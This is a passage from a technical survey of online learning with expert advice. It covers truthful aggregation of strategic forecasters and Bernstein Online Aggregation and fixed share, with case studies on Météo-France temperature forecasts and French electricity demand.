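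In the 2009 version, follow the leader, the simple average and the Bayesian mixture each failed badly on some natural part of the data, although none did poorly throughout. The main practical advantage of the Aggregating Algorithm over these simpler methods on these matches was therefore its consistency. The weighted average with η = 1 was just as consistent on the full data sets, but it has no comparable guarantee.

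### Experts judged by different cost functions

The Bayesian mixture's result in tennis is a mild case of optimizing the wrong cost. *Multiobjective Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, 2010) describes a sequence of forecasts by two experts on which the Aggregating Algorithm for logarithmic cost has a regret of at least T/10 in squared error after T rounds, for almost every T. That is at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The Aggregating Algorithm for squared error can fail similarly when measured by logarithmic cost.

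In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009), each expert judges both his own predictions and the algorithm's by his own cost function. If every cost function is mixable and proper, a single algorithm can keep its regret relative to each expert below (ln K)/η, where η is the mixability constant of that expert's cost function. The bound is the same when all the experts share one cost function.

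A cost is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability b minimizes his expected cost by reporting b. For squared error, the expected cost of reporting p is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is lowest at p = b. Logarithmic cost is also proper, but absolute error is not. Its expected value is b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p, a straight line in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless b is exactly ½.

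Chernov and Vovk use a method called defensive forecasting. For each expert, it tracks Q = e^(ηR), where R is the algorithm's regret so far relative to that expert, measured by the expert's own loss function.

1. Every Q starts at 1, so their average is 1.
2. In each round the algorithm chooses a forecast for which the average of the Qs cannot rise, whichever outcome occurs.
3. The Qs are never negative and their average stays at or below 1, so no single Q can exceed K. Hence R ≤ (ln K)/η for every expert.

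The second step works because the cost functions are proper and mixable. Under these conditions, if the algorithm forecasts π and the event has probability π, the average of the Qs does not rise in expectation. If neither 0 nor 1 is a safe forecast, then for some π in between, the average changes by the same amount under both outcomes. That amount equals the expected change, so it cannot be positive.

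The same method can give bounds for several cost functions at once if it treats each pair of an expert and a cost function as a separate expert. Four tennis bookmakers and two cost functions, logarithmic cost and the Brier score, make eight pairs, so the bound for each cost function rises from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 8 = 2.08. Chernov ran this algorithm on the tennis data. The method also works when experts abstain in some rounds, because the algorithm can assign them a constant cost in those rounds.

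Chernov and Vovk's algorithm needs the cost functions while forecasting. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) proves that one forecaster can have low regret for every mixable proper cost at once. The regret is of order T^(1/3) × (ln K)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms of T and a constant that depends on the cost function. For 10,000 rounds, T^(1/3) is about 22, while √T is 100. These results don't cover some common costs. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) notes that costs with a V-shaped graph and a cost of 1 for each wrong yes/no answer are not mixable.

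### Experts who want influence

The bookmakers had set their odds long before the experiment, so they could not adjust them to gain weight in the algorithm. Other experts may have a reason to adjust their forecasts in this way. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls and published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose business. Forecasters also misreport for other reasons. For example, some consumer weather services have reported a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent, because people dislike unexpected rain.

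In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, each expert wants to maximize his expected weight after the round. The algorithm multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the expert's report and the outcome. Honest reporting is always optimal if and only if this factor is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the factor's expected value is highest when the expert reports honestly. Experts then also gain nothing by colluding, because a group's total expected weight is highest when every member is honest.

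The standard factor 1 − η × cost meets the condition for squared error but not for absolute error. Suppose one expert believes that the chance of rain is 0.49 and another is certain of rain. Under absolute error, the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1. Their beliefs average 0.745, which favours rain, but their reports average 0.5, which favours neither outcome.

Such exaggeration can double the worst-case cost of the weighted majority algorithm, from two to four times the best expert's. Suppose one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and an adversary makes the algorithm wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better expert is wrong at most T/2 times. If he was almost undecided whenever he was wrong and certain whenever he was right, his true beliefs cost about ½ in each wrong round and nothing in the others. Their total cost is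 then at most about T/4, while the algorithm's is T.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers design truthful algorithms that reduce this factor to 2 + √2, or about 3.41, without randomization and to 2.62 with it. They also prove that with absolute error, under mild conditions, no algorithm's regret per round can approach zero relative to the experts' true beliefs. An expert who considers both outcomes equally likely has the same expected absolute error whether he reports 0, ½ or 1, but a strictly proper rule must give him a higher expected weight for reporting ½. The weights therefore don't match the absolute errors that the algorithm is meant to minimize.

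Even a proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts if the weights shrink exponentially. In the Aggregating Algorithm for the Brier score with two outcomes, an expert who believes that a player has a 0.6 chance of winning maximizes his expected weight by reporting about 0.87. In the Bayesian mixture he would report 1, although he would lose all influence if the player lost. Experts have much less incentive to exaggerate at low learning rates, where the exponential is close to a straight line. With η = 0.1 instead of 1, the best report under the Brier score is about 0.61.

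*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that standard online learning algorithms are approximately truthful. It uses this result to design forecasting competitions that can select a forecaster within ε of the best using a number of events proportional to (ln K)/ε².

### Competing for a share

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) objects that an expert's influence depends on their share of the total weight, so doubling every weight leaves each expert's influence unchanged. When experts care about their shares, they can gain by misreporting their beliefs under the standard update, even with squared error.

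In their example, one expert thinks an event has a probability of 0.5, and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of the first expert's weight becomes a larger share of the total. He therefore cares more about doing well in that case and reports more than 0.5. With ten experts and η = 0.1, his best report is about 0.52.

Freeman and colleagues solve this problem with a wagering mechanism, in which experts bet on the accuracy of their forecasts relative to the others'. In each round every expert bets a fraction η of his current probability of being picked. The new probability is

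old probability × [1 − η × (own cost − weighted average cost)].

The probabilities still add up to 1 after this update. Each expert's new probability is also linear in his own cost, so he maximizes its expected value by minimizing his expected cost, which means reporting honestly if the cost is proper. The regret is at most 2√(T ln K), or 303 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. Hedge's bound is 107 when the experts are honest. By Jensen's inequality, the 2√(T ln K) bound also holds for a blend of the experts' forecasts if the cost is convex. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the same wagering mechanism to combine probability forecasts from language models.

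Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithm on forecasts of American football games from a public FiveThirtyEight contest. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–2019 season, 302 made a forecast for all 267 games, and the researchers drew groups of experts from those 302. The truthful algorithm's regret was almost identical to that of the standard update with factor 1 − η × cost, but higher than Hedge's. All the algorithms received the same reports, so the experiment does not measure how much worse the standard methods would do if forecasters adapted to them. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm can have a better regret bound for exp-concave costs, where blending by Hedge's weights already achieves regret of order ln K with honest experts.

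Truthfulness is harder to combine with low regret under bandit feedback. Freeman and colleagues' bandit algorithm has a regret bound of order T^(2/3), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) proves that no choice of the algorithm's parameters gives a better worst-case bound.

These guarantees of honesty cover only experts who care about their influence in the next round. An expert competing for an end-of-season prize may still gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) give the first algorithm proven to achieve both low regret and honesty when experts care about any later round.

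Before each pick, the algorithm draws one expert at random for every past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × his cost in that round. It then picks the expert with the fewest points, using a little noise to break ties. An expert's report affects only his own chance of a penalty point, and with a strictly proper cost, only an honest report minimizes that chance. The proof assumes that each expert considers the rounds independent.

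The algorithm's regret is of order √(TK), up to a logarithmic factor in T. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, √(TK) is 316, while √(T ln K) is 152. Other algorithms achieve the √(TK) rate under bandit feedback. This algorithm sees every expert's cost, but as in the bandit setting, each pick uses only one expert's cost from each past round. Komiyama and his co-authors suspect that no truthful algorithm for such experts can improve on √(TK), but have not proved it.

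## Temperature forecasts at Météo-France

A weather model's forecasts don't depend on the weight an algorithm gives it, so strategic misreporting is not a concern, and thermometer readings reveal the error of every forecast. For several years Météo-France, the French weather service, has blended temperature forecasts with an algorithm called Bernstein Online Aggregation, which it runs on the most recent 60 days of data. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares this algorithm with three others and with the method the US National Weather Service uses.

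### Eleven forecasts of one temperature

The data cover 33 French weather stations from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023. Each midnight run of the weather models gives forecasts for 18 lead times, from 6 to 84 hours ahead. Pfitzner and colleagues run a separate copy of each algorithm for every pair of station and lead time, which makes 594 games of 1,253 rounds each.

Three of the eleven experts are weather models: AROME, which covers part of Europe on a 1.2-kilometre grid, and the global models ARPEGE and IFS. Three more are versions of these models corrected for each station by a machine-learning method that has learned the model's systematic errors there. The other five are the 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent quantiles of an ensemble, which is a set of slightly different runs of the same model. These quantiles are also corrected for each station. The real temperature should fall below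 the 10 per cent quantile only one time in ten, so this quantile is usually too cold as a forecast.

The cost is the squared error. The study reports its results in degrees, as the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average cost.

### Bernstein Online Aggregation

The algorithm forecasts a weighted average of the experts' temperatures. After each round it updates every expert's weight in four steps.

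1. It subtracts the weighted average of all the experts' costs from the expert's own cost. The result, r, is the expert's excess cost, which is negative if the expert did better than average.
2. It adds 2.2r² to a running total V for that expert and sets the expert's learning rate η to 1/√V.
3. It adds r + ηr² to the expert's running score.
4. It makes the new weight proportional to η × e^(−η × score).

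Suppose two experts with equal weights forecast 12°C and 9°C in the first round, and the actual temperature is 10°C. Their costs are 4 and 1, so their excess costs are 1.5 and −1.5. Both learning rates are 0.45, the scores are 2.51 and −0.49, and the new weights are 0.21 and 0.79. The weights would be the same in degrees Fahrenheit, because the learning rates adjust to the size of the costs. The algorithm therefore requires neither the range of the costs nor the number of rounds as input.

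The term ηr², which Hedge lacks, penalizes an expert whose costs are often far from the average in either direction. Wintenberger (2014) introduced it in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* and proved a regret bound. The proof is short if all the experts share one fixed learning rate, each starts with a weight of 1/K, and ηr never exceeds ½.

1. For any x of at least −½, e^(x − x²) ≤ 1 + x. Set x = −ηr for each expert and take the weighted average over the experts. The excess costs average to zero, so the average of e^(−ηr − η²r²) is at most 1.
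2. This average is the factor by which the total weight changes in a round, before rescaling. The total therefore never rises above 1, and neither does any single expert's weight.
3. An expert's final weight is (1/K) × e^(−ηΣr − η²Σr²), and −Σr is the regret relative to that expert. Taking logarithms gives

Regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σr².

With the best η, the bound is 2√(ln K × Σr²). It is called second-order because it depends on the squared excess costs instead of the number of rounds. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and costs between 0 and 1, the bound is 30 if the excess costs are typically 0.1, while Hedge's bound is 107. Hedge's bound is lower if the excess costs are typically above about 0.35.

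The best η depends on Σr², which differs between experts, so the algorithm gives each expert its own learning rate. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven had used the same idea in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) for two related algorithms, ML-Prod and ML-Poly, which Pfitzner and colleagues also tested. In a later paper, *Stochastic Online Convex Optimization. Application to probabilistic time series forecasting* (2021), Wintenberger shows that setting the rates during the game changes ln K in the bound to ln K + ln ln T, apart from smaller terms. For eleven experts and 1,253 rounds, this raises the term from 2.4 to 4.4.

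The bound is most useful when one expert is clearly better than the rest. As that expert's weight approaches 1, the weighted average cost approaches the expert's cost, so the expert's excess cost shrinks toward zero and Σr² almost stops growing. Gaillard and colleagues prove that if the rounds are independent and the best expert's advantage is at least Δ, the pseudo-regret is at most of order (ln K)/Δ, as it is for Hedge with a falling learning rate.

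### The gradient trick

These bounds compare the algorithm with single experts, but a fixed blend, such as 60 per cent of one model and 40 per cent of another, may predict better than any of them. The algorithm cannot treat each blend as an expert because there are infinitely many. The gradient trick avoids this problem by changing the costs.

Let ŷ be the algorithm's forecast, y the observed temperature and x an expert's forecast. The trick replaces the expert's squared error with 2(ŷ − y)x, where 2(ŷ − y) is the slope of the algorithm's squared error. The excess cost is then 2(ŷ − y)(x − ŷ), which is negative if moving the blend toward the expert's forecast would have brought it closer to the observed temperature.

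Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.9 and forecasts 12°C, expert B has a weight of 0.1 and forecasts 7°C, and the temperature turns out to be 10°C. The algorithm forecasts 11.5°C. A's squared error is 4 and B's is 9, so with ordinary costs B would lose weight. With the new costs, A's excess cost is 1.5 and B's is −13.5, so B gains weight. This shift is in the right direction, since weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given exactly 10°C.

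To see why the trick works in general, let z be the forecast of any fixed blend. Then

(ŷ − y)² − (z − y)² = 2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − z) − (ŷ − z)².

The left-hand side is the algorithm's regret relative to the blend in that round, and it is at most 2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − z). Because z is a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, this bound is the same weighted average of the algorithm's regrets relative to single experts under the new costs. So if the algorithm has low regret relative to every expert under the new costs, it also has low regret relative to every fixed blend in squared error.

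A guarantee against a stricter benchmark does not ensure better forecasts. Pfitzner and colleagues tested exponential weights with and without the trick because the bound is larger with it.

### Results

The table gives the RMSE over all stations and lead times, in °C. The last four rows do not depend on the choice of costs.

| Method | Ordinary costs | Gradient trick |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein Online Aggregation | 1.26 | 1.24 |
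| Exponential weights | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| ML-Prod | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| ML-Poly | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| US National Blend of Models | 1.31 | |
| Best fixed blend in hindsight | 1.23 | |
| Best single expert in hindsight | 1.37 | |
| Plain average of all experts | 1.41 | |

The best expert and the best fixed blend are chosen separately for each station and lead time, after all the results are known. With the gradient trick, all four algorithms still had significantly lower errors than the best expert in each of the 594 games. None did significantly better in any game than the best fixed blend, which was significantly better than Bernstein Online Aggregation in 78 per cent of games.

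The National Blend of Models subtracts an estimate of each expert's recent bias, then weights the experts in inverse proportion to their recent errors. Both steps use running averages in which older errors count less and less, at a rate fixed in advance. Pfitzner and colleagues applied this method to the same eleven experts, with squared instead of absolute errors, so they did not test the American service's own forecasts. Bernstein Online Aggregation had a significantly lower RMSE than the National Blend in 93 per cent of the games. It also had fewer large errors, with 5 per cent exceeding 2.53°C, compared with 2.64°C for the National Blend, but this difference was not significant in any game.

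The algorithms take about one minute on Météo-France's supercomputer to blend forecasts for roughly 2,500 stations and 32 lead times. If a weather model changes, the weights adapt without retraining.

### How a blend can beat its best expert

With an RMSE of 1.24°C, the algorithm's average cost is about 1.54, compared with 1.88 for the best expert. Over 1,253 rounds its total cost is roughly 400 lower, so its regret is negative. As with the bookmakers' forecasts, blending lowers the cost when the experts disagree. For squared error, the gain has an exact formula:

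(ŷ − y)² = Σₑ w(e) × (xₑ − y)² − Σₑ w(e) × (xₑ − ŷ)².

The first sum is the weighted average of the experts' costs, and the second measures how much their forecasts disagree. In the earlier example with forecasts of 12°C and 9°C, the average cost is 2.5 and the disagreement is 2.25. The blend of 10.5°C therefore has a cost of 0.25, which is lower than either expert's.

Adding an expert can therefore help even if it is no better than the others, as long as it errs at different times. Bernstein Online Aggregation improved as Pfitzner and colleagues added experts. Most of the improvement came from the corrected models, and only a little came from the ensemble quantiles.

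### Why the bounds did not predict the ranking

Pfitzner and colleagues were surprised that exponential weights did better with ordinary costs than ML-Prod and ML-Poly, which both have second-order bounds. They conclude that forecasters have to test the algorithms on data. They also consider the adversarial model too pessimistic for temperature.

The worst-case bound is very loose here. Even if no squared error exceeded 25, the basic bound for exponential weights would allow a regret of 969 over 1,253 rounds. Adding that to the best expert's cost would give an RMSE of 1.63°C, which is worse than the plain average's.

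The exponential weights in the study were also a modified version, with a learning rate that depended on how much the experts' costs had varied. Gaillard and colleagues note that this kind of tuning gives a second-order bound too. That bound uses one measure of variation for all the experts instead of one for each.

The gain from blending probably explains much of the ranking. With ordinary costs, the guarantees limit only the weighted average of the experts' costs and ignore the disagreement term. An algorithm can satisfy them by moving nearly all its weight to the best expert, but it then loses most of the gain from blending. ML-Poly gives no weight to experts that have done worse than the algorithm, and its RMSE of 1.38°C is almost the same as the best expert's. The gradient trick takes the gain from blending into account, and with it the gap between the best and worst algorithms fell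 from 0.12°C to 0.01°C. With the trick, Bernstein Online Aggregation was significantly better than exponential weights in only one of the 594 games.

### When almost every expert is too warm

For about ten days in December 2021, the forecasts made 48 hours ahead for Chamonix, in the French Alps, were far too warm, except for the 10 and 30 per cent quantiles, which were close to the observed temperatures. A weighted average can never be colder than its coldest expert, so no choice of weights would have given a good forecast without these quantiles. But the algorithms gave them almost no weight, because they had usually been too cold over more than 600 earlier days, and ten good days were not enough to restore their weights.

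Low regret does not rule out such failures, because regret is measured against a single expert or blend used for the whole period. The National Blend has a different problem because it removes each expert's bias, after which no expert still forecasts unusually cold weather.

One remedy is a sliding window, which excludes old costs when the algorithm computes the weights. The weights then change much faster, but the average error rises. Pfitzner and colleagues found that the RMSE generally fell as the window grew longer, and that it improved markedly at about 360 days, when the window includes the same season of the previous year. Even with the 60-day window that Météo-France uses, every algorithm did better than the best single expert. A 500-day window was still too long for the algorithms to react to the cold spell in Chamonix.

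### Sleeping experts

Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, address this problem with "sleeping" experts, who make forecasts in some rounds and stay silent in others. The algorithm blends only the experts who are awake. Regret relative to an expert e counts only the rounds when that expert is awake:

Regret relative to e = Σ (over rounds when e is awake) [algorithm's cost − c(t, e)].

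To turn this into the ordinary problem, the algorithm computes its forecast from the awake experts, then assigns that forecast to every sleeping expert. This leaves the weighted average unchanged. A sleeping expert then has the same cost as the algorithm, so the round adds nothing to the regret relative to that expert.

Second-order bounds suit this device because a sleeping expert's excess cost is zero. Its score and learning rate do not change while it sleeps, and Σr² grows only when it is awake. Gaillard and colleagues show that if an expert is awake in 100 of 10,000 rounds, the main term of the bound is at most a tenth of what it would be for an expert who is always awake. Bounds that depend on an expert's total cost lose this advantage, because the expert is assigned the algorithm's cost in every round it sleeps.

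In Part II, the 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent quantiles are asleep by default, and the other seven experts are always awake. Nobody knows in advance when the quantiles will be useful, so a machine-learning method called gradient-boosted trees predicts the error that the algorithm would make without them. The two cold quantiles wake up if the predicted error is at least 0.5°C too warm, and the two warm quantiles wake up if it is at least 0.5°C too cold. The trees' inputs include the disagreement among the experts and the errors at the start of each model run. After the first 100 days, the researchers retrain the trees before every forecast. They chose the 0.5°C threshold and the trees' settings using data from after the test period, September 2023 to February 2025.

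The trees predicted the type of error only moderately well, with a skill score of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, the RMSE fell from 1.24°C to 1.21°C, below the 1.23°C of the best fixed blend. The improvement over the algorithm without sleeping experts was significant in 36 per cent of the games. The new method was significantly better than the best fixed blend in 31 per cent of the games and significantly worse in 23 per cent.

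The gains were largest where forecasting is difficult. For Chamonix at 48 hours, the RMSE fell from 1.68°C to 1.54°C, and during the cold spell the trees activated the right quantiles. At four stations in southern France (Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes), the method did not reduce large errors.

Pfitzner and colleagues also looked at November and December temperatures between −1°C and 1°C, a range in which it is hard to predict whether rain or snow will fall. The RMSE in these cases fell from 1.45°C to 1.29°C. However, they selected the cases by observed temperature, which tends to favour any method that forecasts colder weather.

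To find out what limits the method, they simulated two ideal versions. If the trees always predicted the type of error correctly, the RMSE would be 1.08°C. If the algorithm made no error whenever the quantiles were awake, the RMSE would be 0.89°C. They conclude that better specialized experts would help more than better trees. But the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the second version assumes perfect forecasts while the first still relies on the existing quantiles.

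The paper also bounds regret relative to a sequence of experts that may change every day. For each combination of predicted and actual error type, the bound multiplies the number of rounds with that combination by the largest regret in any of them. Wrong predictions can raise the bound, but even with perfect predictions it can grow in proportion to T, so it does not guarantee that the average regret shrinks.

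Other algorithms, such as fixed share, are designed to follow a best expert that changes over time. In *Temperature prediction with expert agregation*, Pfitzner, Mestre and colleagues (2022) had reported better average forecasts from combining fixed share with Bernstein Online Aggregation and a sliding window. In Part II, Pfitzner and colleagues report that fixed share reacted faster than the algorithms in Part I but added noise. They think it is better suited to long-lasting changes, whereas a biased quantile is usually the best expert for only one or a few days.

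## Electricity demand in France

The operator of the French power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so it needs forecasts of demand, or load. Load depends on weather, the calendar and consumers' habits. A model that forecasts it well in one season may do badly in the next, so the best single expert over a whole year can be a weak benchmark.

An early study by Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, combined 24 models from the power company EDF. Fifteen are variants of EDF's operational model, which splits the load into a seasonal part and a part that depends on the weather. Eight are generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves for effects such as temperature and time of year. The last model looks for past days that resemble the current one. Twelve of the fifteen variants make no forecasts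 in summer, and the additive models stop around public holidays, so these models are sleeping experts.

The test year ran from September 2007 to August 2008. Excluding public holidays, the Christmas period and the days when the clocks changed, it had 320 days, or 15,360 half-hourly rounds. The median load was 56 gigawatts (GW). The best single expert had an RMSE of 0.782 GW. Switching experts at most 50 times, or about once every six days, could have reduced this to 0.534 GW, but choosing the right switches would have required knowing all the outcomes in advance.

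### Regret against a plan with switches

Switching regret uses such plans as the benchmark. For a permitted number of switches m, it is

Σₜ c(t, pick(t)) − min over plans with at most m switches of Σₜ c(t, plan(t)).

When m = 0, this is ordinary regret. Hedge could treat each plan as an expert, but with ten experts and 10,000 rounds, there are about 5 × 10²³ plans with at most five switches.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found algorithms that need only one weight per expert. The simplest, fixed share, adds one step to Hedge. After each round's usual update, it takes a fraction α of every weight and divides the pooled amount equally among all K experts. Each expert therefore keeps at least α/K of the total weight, however bad its record.

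Suppose expert A is right and expert B is wrong for 100 rounds, and then B is right and A is wrong for the next 100. Each mistake halves that expert's weight, and α is 0.01. The table shows the probability of following A after the change.

| Rounds since the change | Hedge | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

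Hedge needs 100 rounds to cancel A's earlier lead. Its expected total cost is 100.5, while fixed share's is 9.7. Yet Hedge's ordinary regret is only 0.5, because A and B each have a total cost of 100. Fixed share recovers in the same number of rounds however long A has been ahead. But it follows the worse expert about 1 per cent of the time even when nothing changes, which adds roughly one mistake per 100 rounds.

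### Why one weight per expert is enough

Fixed share gives the same probabilities as Hedge would if it ran on all the plans with unequal starting weights. Imagine drawing a plan at random: the first expert is a uniform draw, and before each later round there is a chance α of drawing the expert again. A plan's starting weight is its probability under this procedure. For a plan with m switches, this is at least

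(1/K) × (α/K)^m × (1 − α)^(T−1−m).

Hedge's bound with unequal starting weights contains ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the expert used for comparison. Putting in the weight of a plan gives

Switching regret ≤ [(m + 1) ln K + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8.

The best α is m/(T − 1), the proportion of rounds in which the plan switches. With the best η as well, the bound is at most

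√(T/2 × [(m + 1) ln K + m ln((T − 1)/m) + m]).

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 272 for one switch, 533 for five and 1,470 for fifty. Running Hedge on all the plans with at most five switches would give a bound of 522, so the shortcut raises the bound by only 11. When losses such as squared error never exceed 1, Herbster and Warmuth also give an algorithm whose regret depends on the best plan's total cost instead of the number of rounds.

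### What fixed share gained

Devaine and colleagues adapted fixed share to sleeping experts. When an expert falls asleep, the algorithm divides that expert's weight equally among the experts awake in the next round. The researchers used this algorithm to blend forecasts, with the gradient trick described in the section on Météo-France. The table gives the results for the French load.

| Method | RMSE, GW |
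|---|---|
| Best single expert in hindsight | 0.782 |
| Plain average of the awake experts | 0.724 |
| Best fixed blend in hindsight | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 0.623 |
| Best plan with at most 50 switches | 0.534 |
| Best plan with at most 100 switches | 0.474 |
| Best expert in every half-hour | 0.223 |

The first figure makes single experts look somewhat worse than they were. It counts only the half-hours when an expert was active, and these experts were active more often when forecasting was difficult. The plain average is therefore the fairer baseline, and fixed share's error was 14 per cent lower than the average's.

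Most of that gain came from learning weights at all, since exponential weights already reached 0.640 GW. On Slovakian demand, fixed share with ordinary costs had an RMSE of 27.8 megawatts (MW), compared with 28.2 MW for exponential weights with the gradient trick. Switching thus helped in both countries, but only by a few per cent. The forecasts were still much less accurate than the best plan with 50 switches. The theory allows this gap, because even if no expert's error exceeded 3 GW, the bound relative to that plan would permit an RMSE of about 1.2 GW.

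The theory was also a poor guide to the learning rate. The formula for exponential weights allows for errors as large as the highest load, 93 GW, and gives an η of the order of one in a million. At that rate, the weights hardly change and the algorithm performs like the plain average. Devaine and colleagues ran many settings of η and α side by side, and in each round used the weights from the setting with the lowest total cost so far. This is follow the leader applied to settings, and they could offer no guarantee for it. It worked well here, with an error of 0.623 GW, compared with 0.598 GW for the best pair of settings in hindsight.

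### Memory horizons as experts

France entered its first pandemic lockdown on 17 March 2020, and electricity demand changed within days. Models trained on earlier years all failed to predict the change, and fixed share can't correct an error that every model makes.

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) adds experts that correct the forecasts of seven base models. The base models include an additive model, two neural networks and a rule that repeats the previous day's load. All were trained once, on data from 2012 to 2018. Each new expert is a linear formula that combines the seven forecasts and adds a constant, so its forecast can fall outside their range. It refits the formula to past data every day, multiplying the weight of each past day by a factor γ for every day that has passed since. Its memory length is defined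 as 1/(1 − γ). Fifteen experts have memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 days, and a sixteenth gives all past days equal weight.

Suppose experts adjust only the constant, and the load drops 10 GW below every forecast and stays there. After ten days, an expert with a 20-day memory has corrected 4 GW of the error, and one with a 1,000-day memory has corrected 0.1 GW. The short memory does worse in quiet periods because its correction fluctuates more. If daily errors are independent, the fluctuation is about 16 per cent of a typical daily error, compared with 2 per cent for the long memory.

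The theory describes the same trade-off. Let P be the total distance the ideal weights travel over T rounds, and h the memory length. If the data are bounded and the fitted formulas are stable, the expert's total squared error exceeds that of the moving ideal by at most the sum of a term proportional to T/h, a term proportional to hP, and smaller terms. The best h is therefore of order √(T/P) for a given number of base models. Because P is not known in advance, Wang and colleagues make the choice with ML-Poly, one of the algorithms from the temperature study, which blends the 16 correction experts and the seven original models.

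The test covers 746 days from 1 January 2019 to 15 January 2021, with one forecast a day. The errors are in MW.

| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best base model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| ML-Poly on the seven base models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| TabICL, updated daily | 670 | 2,944 | 687 | 1,036 |
| TabICL with a lockdown index | 668 | 1,133 | 700 | 723 |
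| Best single memory in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| ML-Poly on the correction experts | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
| ML-Poly on all 23 experts | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

TabICL is a large pretrained model for tables of data. Its second version also received an index of how strict government measures were. The blend of all 23 experts had a lower overall error without that information. The blend's error was 35 per cent lower than that of ML-Poly on the base models alone over the whole period, and 56 per cent lower during the lockdown.

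The best memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and over 3,000 days afterwards. When the lockdown began, ML-Poly quickly moved its weight to the experts with short memories. Keeping the original models lowered the error before the lockdown from 654 to 623 MW.

These errors are probably lower than they would be in practice, because every method received the temperatures that actually occurred. Wang and colleagues did this to separate adaptation from the quality of weather forecasts. They also never retrained the base models, which left more error for the correction experts to fix. The method needs base models that make different errors. On two other data sets, where the base models made nearly the same errors, it improved accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent.

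Adapting to recent data also matters outside a pandemic. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) tested two adaptive models on French load from January 2024 to June 2026 and found that online updating made a difference for both.

### Three weather forecasts

In practice, a forecast of tomorrow's load depends on a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) use three temperature forecasts, one from Météo-France and two from the European weather centre ECMWF. They run the same adaptive load model on each, which gives three load forecasts to combine. The table shows the RMSE, in MW, for load forecasts made 24 hours ahead.

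| Method | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Météo-France | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF, single high-resolution forecast | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF, ensemble | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Plain average | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights fitted to 2021–2022 | 1,085 | 961 |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

De Vilmarest and colleagues conclude that the plain average provides most of the gain. In 2024 no other method did better. The evidence from 2023 is weaker, since the plain average's error was 15 MW lower than the best provider's, while the best combination's was 30 MW lower. The differences between the methods are small in both years, and the team chose fixed weights because they are simple and slightly better on balance.

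The providers differ more at horizons of a few hours. Météo-France's forecasts lead to much better load forecasts there than the others do, so Météo-France receives a larger fitted weight.

A large spread among the three load forecasts is a sign of uncertain weather. When the researchers included the spread in their estimate of the range of possible loads, the forecasts of extreme loads improved, especially of unusually high ones.

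### When learned weights are worth having

Economists call the success of plain averages the forecast combination puzzle. Part of the explanation is that the best weights can be only slightly better than equal weights when the forecasts are similarly accurate. Suppose two forecasts are right on average and have independent errors, typically 1.0 GW for one and 1.1 GW for the other. The plain average has a typical error of 0.743 GW, and the best possible weights reduce it to 0.740 GW, a gain of 0.4 per cent. A method that has to estimate the weights from a short record may lose more than that. If the typical errors are 1 and 2 GW, however, the plain average has a typical error of 1.12 GW, worse than the better forecast alone, while the best weights give 0.89 GW.

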